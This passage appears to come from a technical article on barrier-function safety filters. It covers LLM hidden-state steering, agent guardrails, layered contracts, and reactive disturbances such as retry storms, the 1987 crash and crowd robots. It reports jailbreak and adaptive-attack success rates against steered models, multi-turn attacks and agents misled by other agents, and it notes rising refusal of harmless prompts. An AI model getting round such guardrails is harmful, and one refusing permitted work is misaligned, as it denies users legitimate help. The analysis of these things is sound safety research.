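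Now suppose that the intervention on the first token differs from the one the filter chose by an error of at most δ. If one unit of control can change dσ/dt by at most L, the error can lower dσ/dt by at most Lδ. The paper's robust proposition tightens the condition by this amount:

dσ/dt, calculated without the error, ≥ −μ(σ) + Lδ

The error lowers dσ/dt by at most Lδ, so the real value is still at least −μ(σ). Therefore h never falls below h_c or its starting value, whichever is lower. This is the worst-case filter applied to σ, except that it uses the largest possible L everywhere. The filter already calculates the control's current effect at every step, so it could use that smaller number instead and be less conservative.

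A designer who does not know δ can leave out the extra term and calculate how much error the filter tolerates without it. With μ(σ) = σ, the surplus can fall to −Lδ but no further, so dh/dt ≥ w(h) − Lδ. Then h stops falling where w(h) = Lδ. Such a point exists only if Lδ is no larger than w̄, the highest value of w between ε and h_c. The disturbance budget is therefore

δ* = w̄/L

In their simulations, Singh and colleagues set ε = 0.1, h_c = 0.3 and β = 2, for which w̄ is about 0.117. If h starts high enough, their formula gives these lower limits:

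| Effect of the error, Lδ | Guaranteed lower limit on h |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.05 | 0.27 |
| 0.10 | 0.23 |
| 0.117 | 0.19 |
| above 0.117 | none |

The guarantee ends abruptly at the budget. The required rate w shrinks to zero near the margin, even though V grows without limit there, so an error large enough to push h below 0.19 can push it all the way to the margin.

The disturbance in this theory is an error in how the system carries out the intervention, not an arbitrary user prompt. The prompt sets the starting state, and if h starts at or below ε, or is already falling too fast, the guarantee doesn't apply. An attacker who finds such a prompt therefore doesn't need any disturbance to get around the guarantee. The proposition also excludes errors in the mathematical model of the layers, for which the paper offers only a sketch.

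The simulated model has two tokens, each a point on a circle. The state is safe if the second token lies within 60 degrees of a fixed direction. The margin is at about 53 degrees and the target at about 37.

| | First-token filter | Barrier Lyapunov filter |
|---|---|---|
| Median closest approach to h = 0, no disturbance | 0.080 | 0.340 |
| Runs that left the safe set, no disturbance | 0% | 0% |
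| Runs that left the safe set, δ = 0.10 | 55% | 18% |
| Runs that left the safe set, δ = 0.20 | 78% | 65% |
| Typical control effort | 0.43 | 24.2 |

The new filter kept a larger distance but used about 56 times as much control effort, and its guarantee assumes that the control has no maximum. Even without disturbances, h fell below the margin in 1.3% of runs. The theorem rules this out for a filter that acts continuously, and Singh and colleagues suspect that the simulation's time steps caused it. They tested disturbances only on the version without the extra term, so the experiment does not test the robust proposition. They also state that the experiment does not confirm the budget, and they make no claims about deployed language models.

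The paper does bound one kind of error in h. The filter needs a smooth classifier, so a designer may have to replace the original with a smooth approximation. If their scores never differ by more than 0.03, a margin of 0.1 on the approximation guarantees at least 0.07 on the original. But this bound only covers the difference between two classifiers, and nobody has a similar one for the difference between a toxicity score and the harm a text does.

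### Steering hidden states

*Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applies its method, BarrierSteer, to real language models. The state is the model's hidden state, the list of numbers for the current token at one of the middle layers. A small neural network learns h from examples of safe and unsafe responses. The labels apply to whole responses, so every token of an unsafe response counts as unsafe, including harmless words at the beginning. The control is a change to the hidden state, and the filter makes the smallest change that satisfies the barrier condition.

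Several barriers can cover different kinds of harm. BarrierSteer merges them into one smooth function,

B = −(1/κ)·ln(e^(−κb₁) + … + e^(−κb_K))

where b₁ to b_K are the separate barriers. B is never larger than the smallest of them, so a positive B means that all of them are positive. A larger κ brings B closer to that smallest value. In a test with 14 categories of harm, the original model gave harmful responses to 22.8% of prompts. A barrier for a single category reduced this to 4.7% on average, and all 14 together reduced it to 0.9%.

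The main experiments used four fairly small models and a steering strength of 0.01. Each cell gives the percentage without and then with BarrierSteer.

| Model | Success of nine known attacks | Success of an adaptive attack | Harmless prompts refused | School maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 → 0.0 | 70 → 53 | 28.0 → 32.0 | 74.2 → 73.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 → 0.8 | 74 → 19.6 | 20.4 → 21.0 | 64.2 → 62.6 |
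| Llama2-7B | 6.1 → 1.3 | 72 → 1.6 | 41.6 → 43.4 | 20.9 → 20.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 → 0.7 | 62 → 24.8 | 27.6 → 29.4 | 24.9 → 13.0 |

The test requests were new, but Tran and colleagues had used the same nine attack methods to build the training data. The adaptive attack, which they kept out of training and which optimises its prompts against the defended model, still succeeded more than half the time on Gemma. They say the method preserves the models' usefulness, and for three of the models it largely does, but on Qwen the share of maths problems solved fell by about half. Raising the steering strength a hundredfold cut the adaptive attack's success rate on Qwen to 2.7%, but the model then refused 77% of harmless prompts.

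Their theorem contributes little to these results. It assumes no disturbance, so that the control fully determines the next hidden state, but in a real model that state also depends on which token is sampled. At a strength of 0.01, the barrier condition requires a violation to shrink by only about 1% per token, so halving it would take about 69 tokens. The large fall in successful attacks is an experimental finding that one would not have predicted from the theorem.

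Tran and colleagues acknowledge that the method gives no strict worst-case guarantee for the generated text, and that its guarantees depend on whether the learned barriers capture the intended property. An automated classifier judged the test responses, and Tran and colleagues cite the same classifier as a possible source of training labels. If that classifier consistently misses some kind of harm, the barrier may learn to miss it too, and the test would not reveal the problem.

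A harmful request can also be spread over several messages. NBF-LLM, which *TRACE* (2026) describes and uses as a baseline, takes a numerical summary of the whole conversation as the state. It learns a barrier function for that state and filters out turns that it predicts would make the conversation unsafe. Here the user's messages do act as the disturbance, but they are bounded only by the training data, which came from four attack methods against GPT-3.5 Turbo. A different attack method, or a model that responds differently, may fall outside that data.

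### Guardrails that predict consequences

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) studies agents, here language models that take actions, and defines failure by what happens in the world rather than by how the text looks. Each task has a failure margin. For a car, it is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge, and for a shopping agent, it is the budget minus the cart total.

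The barrier function h is a safety value, the smallest margin that will occur from now on if the agent does its best to avoid failure. The guardrail estimates this value from a text description of the situation. The control is the agent's next action, which is also text. If the value after a proposed action would be negative, the guardrail substitutes an action from a recovery policy. It learned both the value and the recovery policy by trial and error in a simulator.

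Suppose a cart holds three items at $40 and five at $10, the budget is $50, and the agent can remove only five items before checkout. It can meet the budget by removing the three expensive items and two cheap ones, which leaves $30. If it removes three cheap items first, the total falls from $170 to $140, but the two remaining removals can bring it down only to $60. A good safety value would turn negative when the agent removes the third cheap item, even though a check of the current total would show progress.

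In the driving task, the agent had to steer past obstacles to a goal. Pandya and colleagues compared their guardrail, ReGuard, with a filter given the exact positions, with general language models without special training, and with a policy trained on another model's judgement of single actions.

| Driver | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter with exact positions | 85.2% | 13.2% |
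| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Policy trained on a model's judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard came close to the exact filter even though it is a small model that takes only text as input. However, it overestimated safety. It had classified as safe 44% of the actions from which its own recovery policy then failed. In those cases, the learned h was positive but the car still crashed or left the road.

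The same guardrail also raised the success rate of three other driving agents without retraining. A guardrail that could only stop the agent had fewer failures, but only because the simulation ended whenever it intervened. It did not help the agents reach the goal, and a real car moving at speed would still need to be driven after the guardrail stopped the agent.

The shopping test is weaker evidence. ReGuard kept seven of eight carts within a $50 budget, compared with five for the same model before training and seven for GPT-4o. The test checked only whether the final total was under the budget. An agent could pass by removing the user's medicine and keeping the chocolate, so the result does not show that the agent still did its job.

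Other people appear only in a third task, in which the guardrail advises a driver played by another language model. The ordinary driver has no special instructions, while the reluctant driver is told to follow only advice that seems urgent. The guardrail received the correct action from the exact filter and only had to put it into words. When it gave advice only in danger, failures fell from 54.7% to 25.4% with the ordinary driver, but only from 67.8% to 57.1% with the reluctant one. The paper sets no bound on what a driver may do, so the results describe only these two simulated drivers. A human driver who ignored all advice would leave the guardrail with no control.

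Of these methods, ReGuard ties h most closely to real consequences, because a simulator detects when the car hits something or the cart exceeds the budget. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that many tasks have no simulator that reliably detects failures. It would be hard to build one for an agent that gives medical advice, for example.

### The model as a disturbance

In many proposed systems, a language model chooses the settings for a conventional controller. Du and Chan survey these systems in *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) and treat the model's mistakes as a disturbance. The model should return an ideal setting θ*, but returns θ* + e, where e is its error. They assume a known limit on how often e exceeds any given size. If each unit of error changes the controller's action by at most K, the disturbance to the control is at most K·|e|, and input-to-state stability theory can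 bound its effect.

Du and Chan call this a "design template, not a theorem". Its main weakness is that it assumes a limit on the error, and they identify the lack of such a limit as the gap earlier surveys share.

A simple check can sometimes replace the missing knowledge. Suppose a language model chooses the target load v for the earlier controller u = −0.5(x − v), for which 80 was the highest safe value with δ = 10. If the model writes 85, the error adds 2.5 units a minute, and if it writes 800, the error adds 360. A program that rejects every target above 80 keeps the server within its limit whatever the model writes. A target that is too low only leaves capacity unused. The check works because a single threshold separates safe targets from dangerous ones, which is rarely possible for instructions in words.

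### Contracts between layers

The server's controller relies on the check to keep v at or below 80. Engineers call this an assume-guarantee contract. Each part guarantees something as long as its assumptions hold, and another part has to make those assumptions true.

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that agents based on language models need three layers of this kind. Their example is a care robot that must visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 and bring water if needed:

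- The user layer checks the plan against the instruction and the rules before the robot observes anything. It guarantees that the plan includes only authorised rooms.
- The operational layer assumes such a plan and checks the current conditions. It blocks the visit to Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way, and sets a speed limit for a dim corridor.
- The functional layer assumes that the robot is in approved conditions and under the speed limit. It uses barrier functions to prevent collisions and limit the force of the arm.

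The argument for separate layers is that the necessary information arrives at different times. Checking the plan in advance cannot reveal that Room 15 will be closed, and nobody can check the robot's movements before it moves. This argument is convincing for a robot, but the reason for having exactly three layers is less clear for an agent that only sends messages. The rule that each assumption needs a supplier still applies to such an agent.

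The contracts hold with some probability. If the layers keep their guarantees with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, all three hold with probability at least

p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

however their failures are related. Three layers at 99% each give at least 97%. If the true figure were 97% per task, a robot with ten independent tasks a day would have a failure on about one day in four. The exact probability is the product of p₁, the probability that the operational layer succeeds when the user layer has, and the probability that the functional layer succeeds when both have.

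The paper also gives a supposedly tighter lower bound, which adds the probability that each pair of layers fails together. This bound is wrong when all three layers can fail at once. If they all fail on the same 10% of tasks, the formula gives 0.7 + 0.3 = 100%, although the system is safe on only 90% of tasks. Subtracting the probability of a triple failure corrects the bound. The mistake matters because several layers may rely on the same language model, which would make joint failures likely.

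Nobody can yet estimate these probabilities well. Bensalem and colleagues note that an agent's steps depend on each other, which rules out the usual statistical methods, and that replacing the model means redoing the estimates. The paper contains no experiment, and the figures in its worked example are illustrative.

Bensalem and colleagues also propose contracts in which a small violation of an assumption causes only a small loss in the guarantee, much as in input-to-state safety. This requires a measure of how far apart two behaviours are, and they acknowledge that no such measure exists for the meaning of a plan.

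Even if every layer satisfies its contract, the result is safe only in the ways the contracts cover. Suppose the robot brings water to a patient who must not drink before surgery, and nobody has written a rule about fasting. All three guarantees hold, because the room is authorised, the corridor is approved and the arm is gentle, but the water could still harm the patient.

Messages from other agents expose a similar gap. The user layer checks whether one person's instruction is authorized, but another agent can mislead the robot with a series of statements that are each true. Bensalem and colleagues suggest adding a layer that traces every instruction back to a verified person. This tracing would show who asked for an action, but the action could still be a mistake.

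## Disturbances that react to the controller

A disturbance bound that holds under one controller may fail under another, because people and programs, unlike wind, respond to what the controller does. For example, users may hurry to submit their jobs when they see a server filling up.

### A rush for the remaining room

Suppose that the others on the server add 10 units a minute as long as at least 20 units are free. When the room h drops below 20, they rush to get their work in and add

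10 + κ(20 − h)

units a minute, where κ measures how strongly they react. An earlier controller always kept at least 30 units free. In its log the others never add more than 10 units a minute, so the designer sets δ = 10 and installs the worst-case filter u ≤ 0.5h − 10, which uses more of the machine. If the agent always proposes more than the filter permits, then below 20 units of room

dh/dt = −(0.5h − 10) − 10 − κ(20 − h) = −(0.5 − κ)h − 20κ

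| κ | Load settles at | Others' rate at that load |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 105 | 12.5 |
| 0.25 | 120 | 20 |
| 0.4 | 180 | 50 |
| 0.5 or more | no limit | no limit |

The log was accurate, but the earlier controller never let the load reach the region where the rush begins, so a longer log would not have helped.

The overrun builds up in rounds. With κ = 0.1, the others add 2 units a minute more than planned when the load is at the limit. The filter sheds an extra 0.5 units a minute for each unit of overrun, so this excess pushes the load 4 units over. The others respond to those 4 units by adding another 0.4 units a minute, which raises the load by a further 0.8 units. Each round is a fifth of the one before, so the overrun totals 5 units. With κ = 0.4, the first round is 16 units and each later round is four fifths of the one before, so the overrun totals 80 units. At κ =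 0.5, the rounds no longer shrink.

For a general filter constant a, the overrun is 20κ/(a − κ), which is finite only if κ is less than a, meaning that the reaction is weaker than the correction. A steeper filter reduces the overrun. With κ = 0.4, for example, raising a from 0.5 to 1 cuts it from 80 units to about 13. The interval between checks limits how far a can be raised.

The designer can also avoid provoking the rush. The filter u ≤ 0.5h − 20 keeps the room at or above 20 while the others add 10 units a minute, so they never start to hurry. But this raises the reserve in quiet periods from 20 units to 40, and it works only if the designer knows the level at which the rush begins.

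### The small-gain condition

The rule that κ must be less than a is a simple case of the small-gain condition. Consider two systems that disturb each other. Suppose that an overrun of size s in one causes a disturbance of at most γ₂(s) to the other, and that a disturbance of size e causes an overrun of at most γ₁(e) in return. The condition is

γ₁(γ₂(s)) < s for every s > 0

so an overrun that travels once around the loop comes back smaller. On the server γ₂(s) = κs and γ₁(e) = e/a.

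Theorems of this kind are much older for stability than for safety. *Input-to-state stability meets small-gain theory* (2024) covers the classical stability version for two systems and a recent one for infinitely many. Romdlony and Jayawardhana promise an analysis of feedback interconnection in the introduction to *Robustness Analysis of Systems’ Safety through a New Notion of Input-to-State Safety* (2017), but their results concern a single system. They assume the system is also input-to-state stable and its disturbance comes from outside, so the results do not cover a disturbance that the system itself provokes.

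*Small-Gain Theorem for Safety Verification of Interconnected Systems* (2020) gave a theorem for connected systems that uses a barrier function for each part. Lyu, Xu and Hong (2022), in *Small-Gain Theorem for Safety Verification under High-Relative-Degree Constraints*, extended the approach to systems where the control reaches h only through several links, as on the modified server. If each part is input-to-state safe and the small-gain condition holds, the connected system is input-to-state safe too. Their example is two inverted pendulums on carts joined by a spring, where each pendulum's controller has to handle the pull from the other.

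Wang, Liu and Jiang (2026) point out in *Input-to-State Safety and Small-Gain Theorems for Large-Scale Nonlinear Systems* that safe parts do not guarantee a safe system. Their theorem covers any number of safety measures that affect each other. It requires a small-gain condition to hold around every loop in the network of influences, but only for negative values of h, where a limit has been passed. Some earlier theorems also required the condition inside the safe set, where it is hard to satisfy if controllers act only near the edge.

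They apply the theorem to robots with a "half-spring" controller. Each robot follows its commanded velocity until it comes within a threshold distance of an obstacle or another robot, then backs away faster the closer it gets. The threshold is larger than the distance the robot must keep, so small violations of the threshold are harmless. The push away from other robots is λ times as strong as the push away from obstacles, with λ between 0 and 1.

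Suppose robots A and B are on a line, with A between B and a post, and B keeps driving towards the post. If A and B are 10 centimetres too close to each other, A may end up as much as 10λ centimetres too close to the post. If A is 10 centimetres too close to the post, the push away from it can keep A and B up to 10/(2λ) centimetres too close to each other. The 2 appears because both robots back away from each other. One trip around the loop multiplies a violation by λ × 1/(2λ) = ½, so the condition holds for every λ. The geometry gets harder with more robots and obstacles, and Wang and colleagues note that this controller fails in some scenarios.

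The theorem requires a gain for every part of the loop. An engineer can calculate the gain of a robot's controller, but nobody has an equation for how strongly a crowd of users will react to a full server. For people and markets, then, the theorem mostly replaces the problem of estimating δ with that of estimating κ. This is still progress, because the designer at least knows what to measure.

### Portfolio insurers in October 1987

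A small fund with portfolio insurance can treat price falls as an outside disturbance, because its own selling hardly affects the price. In 1987, many large investors followed similar rules at once. In Stories.Finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, a member of a task force that studied the crash recalls finding that such programmes covered $60 billion to $90 billion of shares.

A rough calculation shows how selling could lead to more selling. Suppose that insured funds hold $75 billion in shares and all follow the CPPI rule with a multiplier of 5. After a price fall of 1%, they have to sell 4% of their shares, or $3 billion. If sales of $3 billion lower prices by another 0.5%, each fall is half the one before and they add up to 2%. If those sales lower prices by 1% or more, the falls don't shrink. Price data from before the rule became popular would not show this effect.

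The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), known as the Brady commission, concluded that portfolio insurance had made the crash worse both directly and indirectly, according to the Los Angeles Times (1988). The direct effect was the insurers' own selling. Another Los Angeles Times (1988) article describes the indirect effect, quoting the commission's finding that sales by portfolio insurers and a few mutual funds encouraged aggressive, trading-oriented institutions. A trader who expects forced sales has a reason to sell first, much as the users on the server hurry to submit their jobs before the room runs out.

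The CFTC (1988), the American regulator of futures markets, disagreed about how much this mattered. It analysed timed records of trades by large brokers and their clients, and argued that the theory of a downward spiral relied on assumptions that might not match real trading. It thought a spiral explained, at most, a brief, limited adjustment between futures and share prices, and that this adjustment was a result, not a cause, of investors changing their view of what shares were worth.

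The two accounts differ mainly on how strong the feedback was. Even feedback that dies out makes a fall larger, so bad news may have started the decline and the insurers may have deepened it. The trading records show who sold and when, but not how far prices would have fallen if the insurers had not sold, so the case is good evidence that this kind of reaction occurs in markets but weaker evidence of how large it is.

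### Retry storms

Programs often react to an overloaded server by sending it more work. A client that gets no answer within a few seconds usually treats its request as lost and resends it, though the server may still be working on the original. The extra requests slow the server further, so more clients time out and resend.

This can keep a system overloaded long after the original cause has gone. In *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) call such an event a metastable failure and describe these failures as outliers because "nothing in the past points to their possibility". A disturbance bound taken from a log may therefore miss them. Brooker (2021) recommends the paper but thinks it overstates its novelty, since control engineers and people in health care and operations research have long known about such problems.

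The server can fail in this way if κ is larger than a. Suppose κ = 1 and the designer uses the cautious filter u ≤ 0.5h − 25. While the others add 10 units a minute, the load stays at 70 and nobody rushes. If a 15-unit job arrives, the load jumps to 85 and then falls back. But above a load of 90, the others add work faster than the agent sheds it, so if a 25-unit job arrives, the load jumps to 95 and then grows without limit. The operator can bring the load back below 90 by cancelling the job within about 3.2 minutes. After that, the rush has added so much work that the server needs further intervention to recover.

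Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, searched hundreds of public incident reports for this pattern and found 21 cases. They added one from inside Twitter, where two of them worked. Retries sustained more than half of the public cases. In December 2021, for example, a planned expansion at Amazon Web Services overloaded its network, and retries of timed-out connections kept it overloaded. The disruption lasted more than nine hours. Most outages in the study ended only when engineers cut the load, for instance by rejecting requests.

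Public reports often leave out details, so Huang and colleagues had to use judgement, and they mark some of their cases as only plausible. Their total doesn't measure how common this type of failure is, because they searched for it specifically. They also found that it caused at least four of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services in a decade, which is a better indication.

They also calculate how light a system's normal load must be for it to recover by itself. If retries can multiply the work by at most w, the normal load must stay below the capacity divided by w. A client that may retry twice sends each request up to three times, so w = 3. A service that can process 100 requests a second then recovers from any temporary overload if its normal load is 30, because even with every retry it receives only 90. At a normal load of 60, it might receive 180 and never catch up. If clients may retry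 without limit, no normal load guarantees recovery.

Operators rarely run their systems this far below capacity. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. Adding a cache (a store of recent answers) that handles 90% of requests lets the service answer 3,000 a second, but if the cache fails, all 3,000 reach the database. Running in this vulnerable state saves a lot of money and usually causes no problems.

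The Twitter case involved no retries. During a load test on a busy day, longer queues filled the memory of a core service. The service then spent more time clearing memory, which lengthened the queues further. Its success rate stopped falling only after engineers shed enough load, and it stayed below target for many minutes until the service restarted. The extra work came from inside the system, so a limit on other programs' requests would not have accounted for it unless the limit allowed for a smaller capacity.

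### Pedestrians and cautious cars

People may also react to a controller's caution by taking more risks around it. In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, Millard-Ball (2018) models a pedestrian and a car at a crossing as a game of chicken, in which each wants the other to yield but both lose most if neither does. In his model, the pedestrian waits for a human driver but crosses in front of an automated car, because the automated car is sure to stop. He explains in UC Santa Cruz's *Driving change* that pedestrians know the automated car "will not be drunk or distracted".

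Suppose being hit is 10,000 times as bad for the pedestrian as having to wait. Then stepping out is worthwhile only if the chance that the car fails to stop is below one in 10,000. If human drivers fail to stop once in 1,000 times and automated cars once in a million, a pedestrian who knows this should wait for human drivers but step out in front of automated cars. Measurements of how pedestrians behave around human drivers would then be a poor basis for the automated car's disturbance bound.

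As long as the car can stop in time, people who step out in front of it only delay it. Millard-Ball expects automated cars to lose so much time this way in cities that their adoption may be held back. Stepping out becomes dangerous if people get used to it and start doing it when the car is too close to stop.

This prediction comes from a model that assumes pedestrians can recognise an automated car and trust it to give way. Millard-Ball had not tested it, even informally. The reasoning is plausible, but it is much weaker evidence than the outages or the crash.

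### Making the bound depend on the state

If the designer knows how the others react, the filter can include the reaction. On the server it becomes

u ≤ 0.5h − 10 − κ(20 − h) when h is below 20

and stays at u ≤ 0.5h − 10 otherwise. The reaction cancels out of dh/dt, so the load never passes 100, whatever κ is. In quiet periods the reserve is still only 20 units, because the extra term is zero at that point. The agent does need more power to shed load. At the limit it has to shed 18 units a minute if κ = 0.4 and 30 if κ = 1.

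Underestimating κ causes the same overrun as ignoring a κ the size of the error. If the filter assumes 0.3 and the true value is 0.4, the load settles 5 units over the limit, as it did when the filter ignored a κ of 0.1. If the filter underestimates κ by 0.5 or more, the overrun again has no bound.

The others may react to what the agent does as well as to how full the server is. Suppose the agent sheds load by cancelling other people's jobs, and they resubmit half of what it cancels. To remove 10 units, it has to cancel 20. If they immediately resubmit everything, cancelling removes no load. A bound that depends only on h doesn't account for this, so the designer would have to make it depend on u as well.

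### Enforcing a limit from outside

A token bucket or a queue in front of the server makes κ irrelevant to the load, because the gateway's rate stays fixed however much the users hurry. This is the strongest available remedy because it doesn't depend on predicting how anyone will react.

Refusing jobs at the gateway does not reduce the demand, however. Clients may resend refused jobs, which can overload the gateway instead. A cap on retries solves this if the operator controls the clients' software. Outside clients may ignore the cap, so the gateway has to be able to reject requests with far fewer resources than the server would need to process them.

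In markets, a limit can itself cause a rush. Associated Press' *Panel Proposes Single Agency to Oversee Wall St* (1988) reports that the Brady commission recommended price limits and coordinated trading halts. Yet WatersTechnology's *Brady Panel Recommendations Leave Room For Interpretation* says a theme of the same report was that difficulty in reaching the markets, including trading halts, overloaded systems and unanswered telephones, had fuelled the fall. Coordinating the halts prevents investors from being shut out of one market while another stays open, but those who expect a halt still have a reason to sell before it starts.

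### Deploying in stages

When the designer does not know κ, the safest way to find it is to approach the limit slowly and measure at each step. The agent could keep 30 units free for a week, then 20, then 15, then 10. With κ = 0.4, the others would add 10 units a minute in the first two weeks, 12 in the third and 14 in the fourth. From the last two steps the designer could calculate κ and predict a rate of 18 units a minute at the limit. If the estimate of κ came close to 0.5, the designer would know to stop there, while the server still had 10 units free.

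This assumes that the reaction grows steadily. If users panic only when fewer than 5 units are free, all four weeks look harmless. A week may also be too short for users to learn that the agent always makes way for them.

A trial can also be too small to provoke a reaction. One insured fund in 1987 would have sold its shares without moving the market, so a year-long trial with one fund would not have shown what happens when many funds sell together. The designer has to estimate the effect of full-scale use separately, for example from how far prices move when someone sells a large block of shares.

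For metastable failures, measurements from ordinary operation are even less informative, since the system behaves normally until a shock pushes it past the tipping point. On the server with κ = 1, a trial at a load of 70 would go well as long as no job larger than 20 units arrived. A deliberate shock would reveal the problem, but it can also bring down the real service, as Twitter's load test did. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) proposes looking for such conditions with queueing models, simulators and imitations of the service instead. *Modeling Metastability* (Haeberlen, 2025) sketches a simple model that predicts whether a system has metastable states. Engineers can run these models as close to failure as they like, but the models can include only the reactions that their designers have thought of.

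## What a margin costs in usefulness

In the staged trial on the server, the operator might stop with 10 units still free. This avoids a runaway rush but leaves a tenth of the machine idle. Every margin reduces usefulness in ways like this, and it helps to count the different kinds of losses separately.

The table compares the plain filter u ≤ 0.5h with the worst-case filter u ≤ 0.5h − 10 when nobody else is using the server.

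| Cost | Plain filter | Worst-case filter |
|---|---|---|
| Unused room | 0 | 20 units |
| Slower work: time to go from a load of 40 to 75 | 1.8 minutes | 4.2 minutes |
| Altered actions: rate allowed at a load of 70 if the agent proposes 12 | 12 | 5 |
| Infeasible tasks: a task that needs 90 units | possible | impossible |

When a person makes the proposals, a margin also reduces that person's control. Someone who asks for 12 units a minute and gets 5 may not know why, and no measure of load captures that.

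### A truck behind a braking vehicle

Alan and colleagues measured how much room a margin leaves unused on a full-size truck, a heavy tractor unit without a trailer. A person steered while a computer controlled the speed, using the position, speed and acceleration that the vehicle ahead sent by radio. The barrier function h was the gap between the two vehicles minus a minimum gap that depended on both speeds. The minimum was 21.5 metres when both travelled at 16 metres a second (58 kilometres an hour) and 2 metres when both stood still. At 16 metres a second, the ordinary cruise controller's target gap was 25 metres.

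In simulation, the plain filter kept h positive when the leader braked hard. On the real truck, the filter consistently failed to do so because the truck responded late to commands. The truck's acceleration differed from the commanded value by up to about 4 metres per second squared. Alan and colleagues treated this difference as the disturbance, set the bound slightly higher at δ = 4.5, and added the tunable ISSf term with ε(h) = ε₀·e^(λh). They tested nine settings, three runs each, and labelled four of the settings A to D. The table starts with the setting that added most to the gap, and distances are in metres.

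| Setting | Added gap at 16 m/s | Lowest h in the runs | Guaranteed lowest h | ε₀ | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 25.43 | 22.09 | −40.5 | 0.8 | 0 |
| | 6.19 | 2.99 | −151.88 | 3 | 0 |
| A | 4.70 | 0.35 | −4.38 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| D | 4.69 | 1.02 | −202.5 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 4.34 | 0.78 | −7.01 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| | 3.54 | −0.45 | −253.13 | 5 | 0 |
| | 3.07 | −0.86 | −7.59 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| | 2.22 | −1.27 | −3.80 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
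| | 2.22 | −1.03 | −5.64 | 0.8 | 0.35 |

Setting B kept the truck more than 22 metres clear of the minimum, but it doubled the gap. Settings A and D each added about 4.7 metres to the gap and kept h positive. Setting A guaranteed that h would stay above −4.38 metres, while D guaranteed only that it would stay above −202.5 metres, which is useless because the truck would have hit the leader long before h fell that far. Alan and colleagues conclude that letting ε vary with h gives a much stronger guarantee for about the same gap.

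That is correct, but even the stronger guarantees do not exclude a crash. The minimum gap at a standstill is only 2 metres, so a guarantee that h stays above −4.38 still permits contact at low speed. The guarantees are also a poor guide to which settings worked. The setting with the best guarantee, −3.80, let h fall to −1.27. The added gap is a better predictor, since all the settings that added at least 4.3 metres, and no others, kept h positive. Much of the protection may therefore have come from following at a greater distance. The experiment did not include a test of the plain filter with a desired gap of 30 metres, which would have shown how much.

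The added gap leaves less room in the lane for other road users, though the truck still travels at the leader's speed. If every vehicle in a lane were 10 metres long, travelled at 16 metres a second and kept a gap of 25 metres, about 1,650 vehicles an hour could pass. Using setting A's gap would reduce this to about 1,450, and setting B's to about 950.

Alan and colleagues recorded a person's hard braking once and sent the same recording to the truck in every run to make the runs comparable, so the experiment did not test how human drivers vary. The bound of 4.5 covers the truck's own errors. For the leader's behaviour, they separately assumed that it brakes at no more than 10 metres per second squared. The bound may depend on the filter. The error came largely from a delay, so it is larger when commands change abruptly, and the engineers measured it before changing the filter.

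### Robots that freeze in crowds

A truck that keeps a longer gap loses little usefulness because the road ahead is open. In a crowd, the same caution can leave a robot with nowhere to go. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) calls this the freezing robot problem. When the surroundings are complex enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours.

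One reason a margin reduces usefulness is that uncertainty grows with time. Suppose people stand at random places and may walk in any direction at 1.6 metres a second, and a robot looks for a spot that nobody could reach within two seconds. Each person rules out a circle with a radius of 3.2 metres, which covers about 32 square metres. With one person per 100 square metres, a given spot has a 72% chance of being free. With one person per 10 square metres the chance is 4%, and with one per square metre it is practically zero.

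A tighter bound on each person helps, whether it comes from better prediction or from inferring what kind of person is ahead, as BeliefSF does. But *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) points out that even predicting every individual perfectly does not solve the problem if the planner has no model of cooperation. Suppose a robot 60 centimetres wide meets people walking towards it with gaps of 40 centimetres between them. If it treats their paths as fixed, it finds no way through. A person in its place would head for a gap and expect the others to move aside a little.

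Trautman, Ma and colleagues built this expectation into a planner in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*. The planner first predicts paths separately for each person and for the robot, then lowers the probability of any combination in which two of them come close together. The robot follows its own path from the most probable combination, so its plan can rely on people making room.

In a university cafeteria at lunchtime, a robot had to cross 6 metres of floor between a buffet, a pizza counter and a soda fountain. It completed 488 runs over about three months, controlled by several different planners or by people using a remote control. At densities near one person per square metre, the cooperative planner performed about as well as the human operators. A planner without cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the cooperative one, and a widely used reactive planner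 failed above 0.55 people per square metre.

Cooperation also required people to notice the robot. In crowds above 0.3 people per square metre, diners hardly noticed the first version. The researchers added camera arms, a head with a tablet for a face, and a sun hat, and people responded well. They also kept an operator within a few metres for emergency stops, who they acknowledge probably influenced the crowd. The results are good evidence that cooperation makes a robot more useful in a crowd, but they do not provide a disturbance bound, because the planner depends on people moving aside and someone looking at a phone may not.

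Later planners have reduced freezing without removing it. *Frozone* (2020) aims to reduce it in crowds of up to one person per square metre without assuming that people cooperate, and notes that avoiding it completely in denser crowds is hard unless they do. *HiCrowd* (2026) reports 20 trials in a busy science museum, where the robot often had to navigate around ten people. The researchers saw no significant collisions or freezing, but the robot's speed was limited to 1 metre a second and it moved only while a supervisor held its handle. By the rule for clean records, 20 trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above 14%.

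In *EvoPlan* (2026), a robot carried out missions in a simulated factory with up to 50 people walking around. With ten people, it stayed about a metre away from everyone and had no collisions. At higher densities, it could no longer find a path outside people's personal zone of 1.2 metres, so it gave up its margin and passed closer to them instead of freezing. With 50 people, it averaged about 2.5 collisions per run.

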